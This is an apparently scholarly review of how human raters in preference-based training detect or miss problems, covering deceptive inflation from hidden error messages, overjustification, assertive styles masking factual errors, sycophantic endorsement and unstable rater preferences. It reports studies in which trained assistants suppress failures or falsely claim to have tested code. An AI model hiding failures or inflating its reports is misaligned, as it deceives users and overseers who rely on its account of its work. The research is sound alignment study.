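Better-informed raters wouldn't fix this, because the rater in the proof already knew everything. The problem arises because the reward counts the forecast again at every step. When a policy gives one answer and receives one score, an accurate forecast doesn't cause this problem, and a developer who wants useful answers should want the label to reflect that forecast.

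*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines the equivalent mistake for raters who choose by regret. In that case, the learned reward scores each action by how far it falls short of the best available action. If this reward is learned exactly, the best policy stays the same, because optimal actions score zero and all others score less. But Marklund and colleagues report that policies trained on learned approximations of it did poorly in a set of test environments.

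### Judging from a log

In all these models the rater sees everything that happens during the clip. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, drop that assumption. Let s now be a whole run of behaviour, G(s) its true value to the rater (its return), and o what she observes, such as a log file. B(s | o) is the probability she gives to run s after seeing o. She values the log at its expected return under that belief:

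value of log o = Σ B(s | o) · G(s), summed over the possible runs

Her choices between logs then follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a multiplier for how consistent she is.

Lang and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. In a simplified version, a successful installation is worth 10 and leaves no message. A failure is worth −4 if the error message appears and −5 if the assistant suppresses it, in which case the log looks the same as after a successful installation.

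If the rater thinks a silent run has probability q of being a success, she values it at 10q − 5(1 − q), or 15q − 5. This is more than −4, the value of an honest error message, whenever q is above 1/15. Even a rater who suspects that nine in ten silent runs have failed will therefore choose a silent run over an honest error message.

At first this works well. Suppose that out of 100 runs, 80 succeed silently, 18 fail with a message and 2 fail silently. Then 80 of the 82 silent runs, or about 98%, are successes. A rater who believes this values a silent log at 9.6, and when she prefers a silent run to a reported failure, she is right about 98% of the time. She doesn't need to know anything about software except that silent runs usually succeed.

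The developer then trains a reward model on her labels and a policy on the reward model. The policy can raise its score just by suppressing every error message. If it still succeeds in 80 runs but now hides all 20 failures, its average score rises from 7.2 to 9.6, while the average true value falls from 7.2 to 7.0. Successes and failures now produce equally silent logs and earn the same score, so training no longer rewards the policy for getting the installation right. If the success rate later falls below 1/15, the average silent run will be worse than a failure that reports its error, but a rater with the same belief will still prefer the silent run.

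Lang and colleagues define two errors to describe such cases. Write G_obs(s) for the value that the rater gives to the log of run s:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

In the example, the rater overestimates each hidden failure by 14.6 and underestimates each success by 0.4. A policy shows deceptive inflation relative to a reference policy if it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater on average. The assistant that hides its failures meets both conditions compared with one that reports them. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

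Suspicious raters create the opposite problem. Suppose a rater thinks there is only a 5% chance that silence means success, so she values it at −4.25. The assistant can print a full record of each successful installation, and she values a printed success at 9, after subtracting 1 point for having to read the record. An assistant trained on her labels learns to print the record every time and to report its failures. Its true average is 6.4, whereas an assistant that reported failures and stayed quiet about successes would average 7.2. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, where a policy reduces the underestimation error but also lowers the true value. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work and leaves no time to discuss what to do next.

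A rater between these extremes can encourage both habits. If she thinks a task with no output has a 50% chance of having succeeded, an assistant scores best by printing a record of its successes and hiding its failures.

Lang and colleagues prove that in their model, if each run always produces the same log and labels are unlimited, a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly best policy that looks worse to her. They optimistically assume that raters calculate expected values and make only random errors around them.

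In Lang and colleagues' original example, the assistant installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, which runs on top of it. A success always leaves a message, so silence after the driver step means the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. If hiding a failure loses the rater 1 point, training favours hiding failures over reporting them unless she puts the probability of a hidden failure above 5/6. In simulations, the assistant switched from one behaviour to the other exactly at the threshold given by the formula.

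### What labels can settle when the belief is known

Even a developer who knows what raters believe may be unable to work out what they want. With unlimited labels she can learn how raters value every log, up to a constant, but different returns can produce the same values. Suppose raters think a silent log is equally likely to be a success or a hidden failure. The log is worth 2.5 to a rater who values a success at 10 and a hidden failure at −5, and also to a rater who values a success at −5 and a hidden failure at 10. From labels on silent logs alone, the developer cannot tell whether a rater wants working software or concealed failures.

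Lang and colleagues describe exactly what remains unknown. A return function G̃ fits the labels as well as the true one if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c

where c is a constant and G′ meets two requirements. It must average to zero under the rater's belief for every possible log, and it must be possible to build it by adding up rewards for the individual states in a run. They call the set of all such G′ the ambiguity and write it as ker B ∩ im Γ. If the set contains only zero, the labels determine the return function up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy.

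The second requirement can rule out the alternatives. In another of their examples, the assistant installs Python and may then install NumPy, a Python library. A silent log means the assistant either installed NumPy successfully or skipped it. All the states in a skipped run also appear in runs that the rater can identify from their logs, so labels on those runs determine the value of skipping. If that value is 1, and a rater who considers success and skipping equally likely values the silent log at 3.5, then success must be worth 6.

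In the CUDA example, however, a successful installation leaves the same message whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so the labels determine only a weighted average of the values of success with and without suppression. A return function fits the labels perfectly even if it gives a huge reward for success with errors suppressed and subtracts enough from ordinary success to keep that average the same. A policy trained on this function would learn to suppress errors.

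Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations where ordinary training never found the best policy. Training with the correction found it in three, although they attribute one of these successes to luck because the theory left some ambiguity. They also prove that without ambiguity, small errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred returns.

Finding out what people believe is harder, because beliefs differ between raters and nobody has complete beliefs about the state of a computer. In work that is so far theoretical, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes describing the behaviour a rater believes she saw by how strongly it shows various features, then treating her feedback as a judgment of that behaviour instead of the real one.

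### When an uninformed label still carries information

The rater who trusted silent logs knew nothing about software and was right 98% of the time. Her labels were informative because she correctly believed that silent logs predicted success for the assistant she was judging, and because that assistant had not yet learned to produce silent logs when it failed.

A label from a rater who sees only the log can't contain more information about the outcome than the log does. With 80 successes in 100 runs, there are 0.72 bits of uncertainty about whether a given run succeeded. The log removes 0.59 of those bits before training, and none once the assistant hides every failure. Lang and colleagues note an exception for a rater who knows the policy and its environment perfectly, since she could work out the policy's average return without looking at any logs. But that helps only with comparing whole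 policies, and she still couldn't tell which of two silent runs had succeeded.

The rater also has to interpret the visible feature correctly. If her belief matches the true share of successes among silent runs, her overestimates and underestimates cancel on average. A rough belief is enough for choosing between a silent run and a reported failure, because any estimated share above 1/15 leads to the same choice. Marklund and Van Roy's method can recover goals from choices based on false forecasts, so her belief can be even less accurate when the target is what she wants. This doesn't help when the target is usefulness after the fact, because a wrong forecast is then an error in the label.

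Training can break this fit without the rater noticing. Collecting new labels on the new policy's outputs doesn't restore it, because a rater who never learns which silent runs failed has no reason to change her mind. She would need to see the outcome, or at least a simulation of it.

The last condition, that the output can't shift the rater's beliefs, is the hardest to maintain because training rewards any output that makes her more optimistic. In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater always reads logs the same way, and the policy influences her by choosing which log she sees. If the operating system wrote the log and the assistant could not edit it, every failure would leave a message, and the same uninformed rater would be right every time.

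The one-legged robot in Christiano and colleagues' experiment could hardly appear to move to the right without doing so. But appearances can mislead evaluators even with robots. Lang and colleagues mention a case in which evaluators misinterpreted the movement of a simulated robot hand. They also cite experiments in which language models learned to mislead raters who had little time.

A rater has less independent evidence when judging a chat assistant than when judging the robot, because the assistant writes everything she sees. It can write "I ran this code and it works" just as easily whether or not it ran anything. If that claim has usually been true, a rater who can't run the code has good reason to prefer the answer that includes it, and her label will train the next version to include it more often.

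## What non-expert raters detect and what they miss

An assistant that falsely claims to have tested its code benefits only if raters believe it. Researchers measure how much raters notice by comparing the raters' judgments with a reference standard, such as a known answer, a formula or an expert's opinion. The results depend heavily on the task. Crowdworkers judge answers to reading-comprehension questions fairly well. But when one group looked for factual errors in chatbot answers, they reported the fewest in confident answers and the most in cautious ones, nearly the opposite of what the researchers found.

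### School answers and summaries

Henkel and Hills (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Scale Educational Datasets Combining Crowdworkers and Comparative Judgement*, hired about 40 crowdworkers to judge answers to ten reading questions, each based on a short passage. One question asked who the Normans' main enemy was, based on a passage about their campaigns in Italy, the Byzantine Empire and Armenia. Some raters saw one answer at a time and marked it correct or incorrect, matching the researchers' answer key 73% of the time. Others saw a correct and an incorrect answer side by side and chose the more correct one 86% of the time. If errors are symmetric, the side-by-side format increased the information per judgment from 0.16 to 0.42 bits.

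Raters could achieve much of this gain without judging any better, because seeing two answers gives them two impressions to compare. The textbook model assumes that impressions of correct and incorrect answers follow two normal curves of the same width. Under that model, someone who is right about single answers 73% of the time will be right about 81% of pairs by picking the answer that seems better. The remaining five points may mean that comparing answers is easier than judging them one at a time, but ten questions are too few to be sure. Every pair also contained exactly one correct answer, whereas two chatbot answers may both be wrong.

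About 250 other crowdworkers judged how expressively pupils read aloud in 44 recordings. Expressiveness has no answer key, so Henkel and Hills could measure only how well the crowdworkers agreed with each other. Agreement was 0.70 for ratings of single recordings and 0.78 for comparisons between recordings, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The labellers who compared summaries for Stiennon and colleagues (2020) had far more preparation. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough during paid training, and later dismissed the weakest performers. The labellers' 77% agreement with researchers is therefore partly a result of selection and is weak evidence about untrained crowdworkers.

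Agreement also varied with the pair of summaries. It was about 85% when the best labellers compared a machine-written summary with a human-written one, and about 65% when the weakest labellers compared two summaries from the same trained policy. The researchers agreed with one another about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs and 65% on the hardest.

Some disagreements had little to do with skill. In one post, a woman planning her wedding feared that she would cry in front of her future mother-in-law while trying on dresses. She also complained about her bridal party. Summary A covered both but described her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all, which she hadn't explicitly said. Summary B was accurate but mentioned only the crying. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. The instructions gave more weight to capturing the essence of a post than to accuracy, so the four who chose the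 inaccurate summary may have been following them.

Low-confidence labels were less useful than confident ones, but including them still made reward models more accurate. Leaving out the labellers with the poorest agreement brought no gain. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually used its labels on new pairs instead.

### Teaching a simulated figure to walk

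Crowd labels can disagree with the reference standard and still train a good policy. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, taught a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. In each of ten rounds, crowdworkers compared 200 pairs of clips per task. Fifty people judged each pair after reading a description of the goal, and the majority vote set the label. For comparison, a program labelled pairs using the formula that defines success at each task. The researchers trained reward models on 100 pairs per round from each source.

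The table shows how often the crowd's label matched the program's in the first round and how well the resulting policies performed. A score of 1 means a policy performed as well as one trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Labels matching in round one | Score after round one: crowd / program | Score after the last round: crowd / program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.61 / 0.96 |
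| Walk | 75% | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 / 0.96 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

After one round, the crowd's labels produced better policies than the program's on all three tasks, even running, where the two sets of labels agreed on little more than half the pairs. Some of the disagreement came from ties, which were common in the crowd's labels and absent from the program's. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that the ties helped. The figure's early movements were mostly random, and the program's labels always favored one clip, even when neither looked much like running.

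The crowd's labels fell behind after the tenth round, when training continued without new labels. Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the goal, so the reward model learns too little about the final improvements. Their example of a "walk" learned from crowd labels shows a figure running, with both feet off the ground at once.

The raters' agreement, corrected for chance, rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last. But agreement was a poor way to choose training data. After one round, training on the 100 pairs with the highest agreement gave worse policies than training on a random 100 for standing (0.55 against 0.66) and walking (0.56 against 0.87). For running, the two sets gave about equally good policies.

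The comparison favours the program in one respect, because the formula that generated its labels also scored the finished policies. A policy trained on labels from a crowd with a slightly different but reasonable idea of good walking would score lower.

### Errors behind a confident tone

People can easily see whether a figure is upright, but factual errors are harder to spot. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) measured how many of these errors raters overlook. The prompts asked for a summary of a news article, a product description or instructions for doing something. In the first experiment, the answers came from four language models and from people. The second experiment left out the human-written answers and added a fifth model, Llama 2.

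The raters were crowdworkers with English as their native language and perfect approval records, and they saw two answers at a time. One group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group checked the same 900 answers for ten types of error:

- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
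- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- wrong format or length
- irrelevant material
- factual error
- misrepresenting the prompt
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues then calculated how much each type of error lowered the overall score. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors and misrepresentations of the prompt lowered it much less. Four types had no measurable effect, but they appeared in fewer than 1% of answers, so the experiment can't show whether they would affect raters' scores if they were more common.

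Raters may have given little weight to factual errors because they didn't care about them or didn't notice them. The calculation can't separate these explanations, since crowdworkers also supplied the error marks. An attention check suggests that raters were at least trying. The researchers inserted some answers written for a different prompt, and raters scored these below the answer beside them more than 97% of the time. But the error-checkers also marked the misplaced answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often, although answering the wrong question doesn't make a statement false. The researchers suspect that a bad first impression influenced the more detailed judgments.

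In the second experiment, the researchers varied the style of the answers. A hidden instruction told the model to sound cautious and uncertain, to sound authoritative and persuasive, to use simple words as if talking to a child, or to use technical language like an expert. Other raters confirmed that the instructions worked, though they also tended to see simple answers as less assertive. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 answers, and the researchers checked 300 themselves as a reference standard. The table gives the share of answers with each error, excluding refusals.

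| Style | Factual error: crowd | Factual error: researchers | Misrepresents the prompt: crowd | Misrepresents the prompt: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Technical | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

For answers written without a style instruction, the crowd flagged factual errors about a fifth as often as the researchers did. The crowd flagged them more than half as often as the researchers in cautious answers, but less than a tenth as often in assertive ones. The researchers found errors in assertive answers about twice as often as in cautious ones, while the crowd found them in assertive answers less than a third as often as in cautious ones. A reward model trained on the crowd's judgments of accuracy would therefore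 learn to favour the assertive style, which was less accurate.

The cautious answers may have had fewer errors because they were usually shorter and made fewer claims. Technical language had little effect on how many factual errors the crowd reported, but it made repetition harder for them to notice. The researchers found repetition in 15.2% of technical answers, while the crowd found it in only 3.2%.

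Raters were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 per pair and a median of over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error.

The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The researchers marked 300 answers, about 60 per style, so rates of 24.6% and 12.5% correspond to roughly 14 and 6 faulty answers. They also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their marks are not strictly unbiased. Pooling the crowd's marks may have hidden some errors. In the first experiment, the team kept the most common of four raters' marks, which dropped any error that only one rater spotted, and the second used a similar procedure. Pooling could explain why the crowd's rates were low, but not why they were lowest for assertive answers. The models date from 2023, so the rates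 are out of date.

Overall scores also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68) and, less strongly, with complexity (0.53). Raters may have rewarded confidence, or good answers may have seemed more confident to them. At a given level of quality, Llama 2, which was trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models. Hosking and colleagues treat this as preliminary evidence that training on preferences increases assertiveness more than quality.

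### Code and medicine

Style can also distract people who judge code. In a 2023 study by Kabir and others, cited by Hosking and colleagues, people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's team attributed this preference to the answers' wordy, chatty style. People still preferred the human answers more often, and the two percentages don't show how often a wrong answer beat a correct one.

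A rater who prefers longer answers would judge code poorly. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) paired correct and incorrect answers from the same language model, using automatic checks to tell them apart. A "naive verbosity" baseline, which favors longer answers, picked the correct answer in 50% of mathematics pairs but only 31% of coding pairs, which is worse than chance.

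*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) found that lay people considered AI-written medical answers as valid as doctors' answers, despite the AI's low accuracy. A rater who trusts AI answers this much has no reason to mark down a fluent answer that is medically wrong.

### Agreement that looks like support

An answer can also win approval by agreeing with the person who asked. Hosking and colleagues summarise *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and others, 2023) as finding that optimising models for preferences can sacrifice truthfulness for sycophancy, or excessive agreement with users. This would happen if raters sometimes chose an agreeable answer over a true one.

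Emotional support is a difficult case because agreement can look like kindness. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no assigned role, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. Two other language models scored each answer on soothing (comforting the poster), reframing (offering another way to see the situation) and endorsement (agreeing with the poster about what caused the problem or who was in the wrong). Answers in both roles were more soothing than the default answers, but the friend answers endorsed more and reframed less, while the therapist answers did the reverse.

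The researchers then showed 94 American adults one post each and its three answers, so that about three people judged each answer. Two raters from a university counselling programme coded 60 of the same 90 answers. Both trained raters marked a form of endorsement as present in 30 cases, and the majority of lay raters agreed in 18 of them (60%). Lay majorities agreed with the trained raters in 67% of such cases for reframing and 86% for soothing. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluations tend to overlook endorsement.

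But their figures also fit a milder explanation, that the lay majority could distinguish endorsement about as well as soothing but needed stronger evidence before reporting it. When both trained raters marked something as absent, the lay majority still reported it 14% of the time for endorsement, 20% for reframing and 41% for soothing. Subtracting these false alarm rates from the correct detection rates leaves 46, 47 and 45 percentage points. Individual raters were much less reliable, with agreement of 0.08 on endorsement and 0.29 on soothing, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

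The lay raters gave friends an overall helpfulness score of 2.87 out of 4 and therapists 2.78, a difference small enough to be chance. Labels based on helpfulness would therefore contain very little information about which answer endorsed the poster's view, and a model couldn't learn from them to endorse it less. The scores don't show that raters favour agreement, but the raters were reading about someone else's troubles and may have been less tempted by agreement than the poster would have been.

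An earlier study, *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025), compared how three experts and a varying number of crowdworkers judged emotional support in 200 conversations about personal problems. The crowdworkers were more generous, giving higher average ratings on 18 of 21 questions. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated the person's trouble as something everyone goes through. One crowdworker agreed, but another thought it validated the person's emotions.

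In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. In the one dataset where crowdworkers received an hour of training, they still didn't reach the experts' level. Averaging several crowdworkers' ratings didn't match the experts either.

A rater who scores every answer one point too high still prefers the same answer, so generosity alone doesn't distort pairwise comparisons. But mistaking a dismissive reply for a validating one can change which reply the rater prefers.

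### What makes a task suitable for non-experts

The evidence is strongest that non-expert raters can detect large, visible differences in quality. Stiennon and colleagues' labellers agreed more with researchers on pairs of summaries that were further apart in quality, and the researchers also agreed more with one another on those pairs. The results for the simulated figure fit this pattern, since the crowd's labels worked best while the figure's movements were still crude. But the early and late clips also differed in other ways, so the summaries provide clearer evidence.

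Raters also seem to detect more errors when checking is quick, though the evidence for this is less direct. Having the necessary information on the screen is not enough, since Hosking and colleagues' crowd reported misrepresentations of the prompt only about a third as often as the researchers did, although finding them required only comparing the answer with the prompt. Henkel and Hills' raters also had the source text and did much better, but their passages and answers were short. The time a check takes may therefore matter more than whether it is possible. Hosking and colleagues' raters agreed most about refusals (0.94), which are obvious at a glance, and least about factual errors (0.64). These comparisons are between different tasks and errors, so a proper test would make the same check easier for some raters than for others.

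The evidence is weakest for the claim that non-experts judge familiar content better. Most people have comforted a friend, but lay raters agreed poorly about what supportive replies were doing. Few crowdworkers probably knew much about the Normans in Armenia, but the passage contained the information they needed. Familiarity should help when a rater already knows the fact in question, as the journalist knew the president's name, but none of these experiments isolates that effect.

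### When the experts disagree

Experts make mistakes and disagree with one another, so failing to match them is not always a failure. Chi and colleagues' two trained raters agreed well about soothing (0.80, corrected for chance) but only moderately about endorsement (0.40, with a margin of error stretching from 0.04 to 0.64). Kumar and colleagues' experts had a median agreement of 0.58 across the 21 questions. The crowd's median agreement with them was 0.33. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20, but its table supports the higher figure.)

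Experts can also share a bias. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, physicians rated AI-written answers as less accurate and less complete when they knew where the answers came from. The experiment had only three evaluations in each condition, but it suggests researchers should hide the source from expert raters too.

The objection has limited force for factual errors, because anyone can look up the facts. If the crowd had been right about the chatbot answers with no style instruction, about four in five of the factual errors that Hosking and colleagues reported in them would not be errors.

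Supportiveness can't be checked against a reference answer. Chi and colleagues note that agreeing with someone who has been treated unfairly can be appropriate, so correctly judging that an answer endorses the poster's view doesn't settle whether the answer is bad. Recipients may also judge support differently from experts. On the six questions for which Kumar and colleagues had recipients' ratings, crowdworkers' ratings matched them better than experts' ratings did (0.33 against 0.11). The researchers caution that crowdworkers and recipients may both have rated generously to be polite, which would produce a match without any shared insight. Still, if the goal is to measure how a reply feels to its recipient, an expert's label may be worse than a crowdworker's.

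Expertise is also narrower than a job title suggests. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes two levels of expertise in evaluating long research reports. "Near-experts" judged reports on questions close to their field, while "deep experts" wrote their own questions on topics they knew intimately, ideally from their own research. Both groups judged the reports criterion by criterion, whereas randomly assigned raters gave an overall preference. Differences between the experts' labels and the other raters' labels could therefore come from the type of judgment requested as well as from expertise.

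In Stiennon and colleagues' study, researchers agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed. One person may have pointed out something another had missed, but colleagues can also talk each other into the same mistake. Even a labeller who notices both the inaccuracy in wedding summary A and the omission in wedding summary B has to decide which matters more.

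## Whether raters have a stable preference to report

The labeller choosing between the two wedding summaries may never have thought about which kind of flaw is worse. The Bradley–Terry model treats her choice as a noisy report of scores she already had in her head. Since the 1960s, survey researchers and psychologists have found that people often answer questions without having such a definite view to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many preference labels have the same problem, and that developers should check for it before deciding how to combine labels.

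### Answers without a preference behind them

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same survey questions months apart, their answers on several political issues were only weakly correlated. Many seemed to have no opinion and to have answered more or less at random. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and offering "I don't know" as an option can greatly change a survey's results. Well-informed people also give them on questions they haven't thought about.

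PRISM, the collection that supplied the pair about South Africa's president, contains a likely example of a rater without a stable preference. A user wrote "Hello" and the model replied "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The same rater scored this reply on three occasions, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100.

A person may also form a preference while answering. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people who chose one of two gambles often put a higher price on the other. Someone with a settled ranking would have favoured the same gamble both times. Slovic later argued that people construct many preferences from whatever considerations seem relevant when they are asked, so a different form of question can produce a different preference. Another PRISM rater scored a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 on one occasion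 and 54 on another. The rater may have found the answer balanced one time and evasive the other.

Raters can also hold firm preferences but understand the question differently. Suppose two raters are asked which reply about a rash is more helpful, a detailed explanation or a short reassurance. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean informative will consistently pick the explanation, while one who takes it to mean comforting will pick the reassurance. A developer might conclude that their values differ, when a clearer instruction would have made them agree.

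### Different scores from the same rater

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for unstable preferences in PRISM and in *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which American raters scored the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. They used a program that measures similarity of meaning to find pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. The two scores differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

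Both figures include gaps that a rater could have good reasons for. Only 65 of the 136 PRISM pairs had identical answers. In the others, raters may have correctly given different scores to different answers. A robustness check in the same paper reports gaps in 24,138 of 43,933 PRISM pairs (55%) at the same similarity threshold. The paper doesn't fully explain the difference between the two sets of pairs, but if the larger set matches prompts without matching answers, many more of its gaps could reflect real differences between answers.

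The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers themselves thought that four of these pairs differed in harmfulness. For example, they considered a request for pupils' personal details more harmful than a question about how a school records grades. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, about 106 of the 240 gaps ran in the direction the researchers expected. (The main text defines the categories differently, but only the appendix's definitions fit the totals.)

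By a stricter count, 78 of the 673 pairs of scores (12%) were inconsistent. In 47 of them, the scores differed by more than 30 points although the researchers judged the two requests equivalent. In the other 31, the rater scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher.

The most extreme case involved two requests for a way to run a nuclear reactor dangerously with its safety systems overridden. One rater gave 100 to the first and 0 to the second. On average, raters scored the first 15 points higher, so the difference in wording produced some shared error if the requests were equivalent. For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of raters had gaps above 30 points, but the average scores differed by only 1 point because the shifts largely cancelled, as random errors do. However, one of the app questions ruled out exploiting weaknesses and the other asked for detailed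 steps, so a careful rater might not have considered them equivalent.

The researchers then read and classified 44 PRISM cases in which one rater had scored exactly the same prompt and answer from the same model at least 15 points apart.

| Classification | Cases | Example | The rater's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | Accurate answer about burying a geocache, a container hidden for a treasure hunt | 89, 15 |
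| Constructed preference | 14 | Cookbook advice in reply to a request for a short story | 100, 50 |
| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | Reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that nobody who leads an insurrection is a good person | 63, 85 |

Non-attitudes account for 25 of the 44 cases (57%), but this is not their share among all PRISM ratings. The researchers selected only cases where identical items received different scores, and they don't report how many received similar scores.

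The classification also depends on whether the researchers could imagine a reason for a stable preference. They classified all 18 inconsistencies on greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because of their rule that such content gives people little to have a preference about. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical scores. The geocaching rater may have had no opinion, or may have wanted more detail the second time.

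### What removing inconsistent raters changes

The paper's most striking result is that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. To identify these raters, the researchers grouped prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, then calculated, for each rater and theme,

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / expected variance in a random set of the same rater's scores

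Most raters had an average ratio below 1, meaning their scores varied less within a theme than they would have by chance. Raters below the median ratio scored prompts an average of 13.2 points higher than raters above it. The researchers conclude that inconsistent raters are systematically more permissive, so their inconsistency is not neutral noise.

But the ratio doesn't use repeated items, so a rater who never changes their mind can still have a high ratio. Suppose two people score five prompts about animal cruelty, ranging from mild to graphic. One gives every prompt 100, for a variance of 0. The other gives 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, for a variance of 800 and an average 40 points lower. Both might give the same scores again a week later. The stricter rater looks more consistent because their scores are capped at 100. Dividing by the variance of a random set adjusts for how widely each person's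 scores vary overall, but someone who gives 100 to every prompt in the harmful themes and 0 to everything else still has a ratio of 0.

The 18.6% is also hard to reproduce from the paper's counts. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called a prompt harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. The total of 28 would be about 18.6% of 150 prompts, so the reported figure may count both sets of flips. If so, removing inconsistent raters flips only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half would also flip some close verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

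Even a correct count wouldn't show which verdicts are better. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) question whether the "true" values behind people's inconsistent answers are real, and warn that people could abuse corrections for inconsistency to remove inconvenient feedback. In PluriHarms, removing the raters with high ratios mostly removes the more permissive ones. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters improves a reward model. They also found that demographics, politics and psychological traits explained little or none of the variation in the ratio, so developers couldn't use them to screen out inconsistent raters in advance.

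### Repeating a pairwise choice

A rater's scores can change while their preference between two answers stays the same. A rater who scores two answers 87 and 60 on Monday, then 54 and 20 on Thursday, prefers the same answer both times. But if the scores are 62 and 60, a three-point shift in one of them can reverse the choice. Testing whether preference labels are stable therefore requires repeating the comparisons themselves.

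*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. Participants compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, one that used details from their personal history and one that did not. One participant had asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The first answer was a question about what "them" meant, while the second used the participant's history to identify "them" as a film trilogy and suggested three separate evenings. The participant slightly preferred the second answer.

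Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

| Strength of the first choice | Same answer preferred after three days | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68% |

Raters apparently used the same scale both times, and it included "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that became ties rather than reversals. With only 75 comparisons, the overall figure has a margin of error of at least 11 percentage points, and the difference between slight and strong preferences could be chance. The researchers nevertheless kept only the "much better" labels for their reward model. The raters' choices were unstable even though they had asked the questions themselves and knew what they wanted from an answer, which should have made their choices more stable.

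Stability may be much higher when the choice is clearer. In the second study of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), most participants gave the same response more than 90% of the time across six repeated moral scenarios. Three of the scenarios were meant to be uncontroversial, and more than 99% of responses to them agreed. On the controversial scenarios, individual consistency ranged from 50% to 100%. Only 5 of 52 people were perfectly consistent across all the repeated scenarios.

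### When a changing choice is still informative

A rater who picks answer A three times out of four may have a weak preference for A. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.1. Thurstone built his scale from the same kind of inconsistency.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reply for many constructed preferences, where a rater weighs legitimate considerations differently at different times. They argue it fails when the rater has no preference at all, or when the choice depends on something the model shouldn't learn, such as which answer appears first.

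Raters without a preference do limited damage if they choose at random. Suppose half the raters prefer A 80% of the time and the other half flip coins, so that A wins 65% of the time overall. The reward model still ranks A higher, but the score difference shrinks from 1.4 to 0.6.

Raters with no opinion distort the labels more when they rely on a visible cue than when they choose at random. Suppose response A is shorter than response B. 40% of raters prefer A and choose it 80% of the time, while the other 60% have no opinion but pick the longer response 70% of the time. A then wins half the comparisons, so the pooled labels show no preference for either response.

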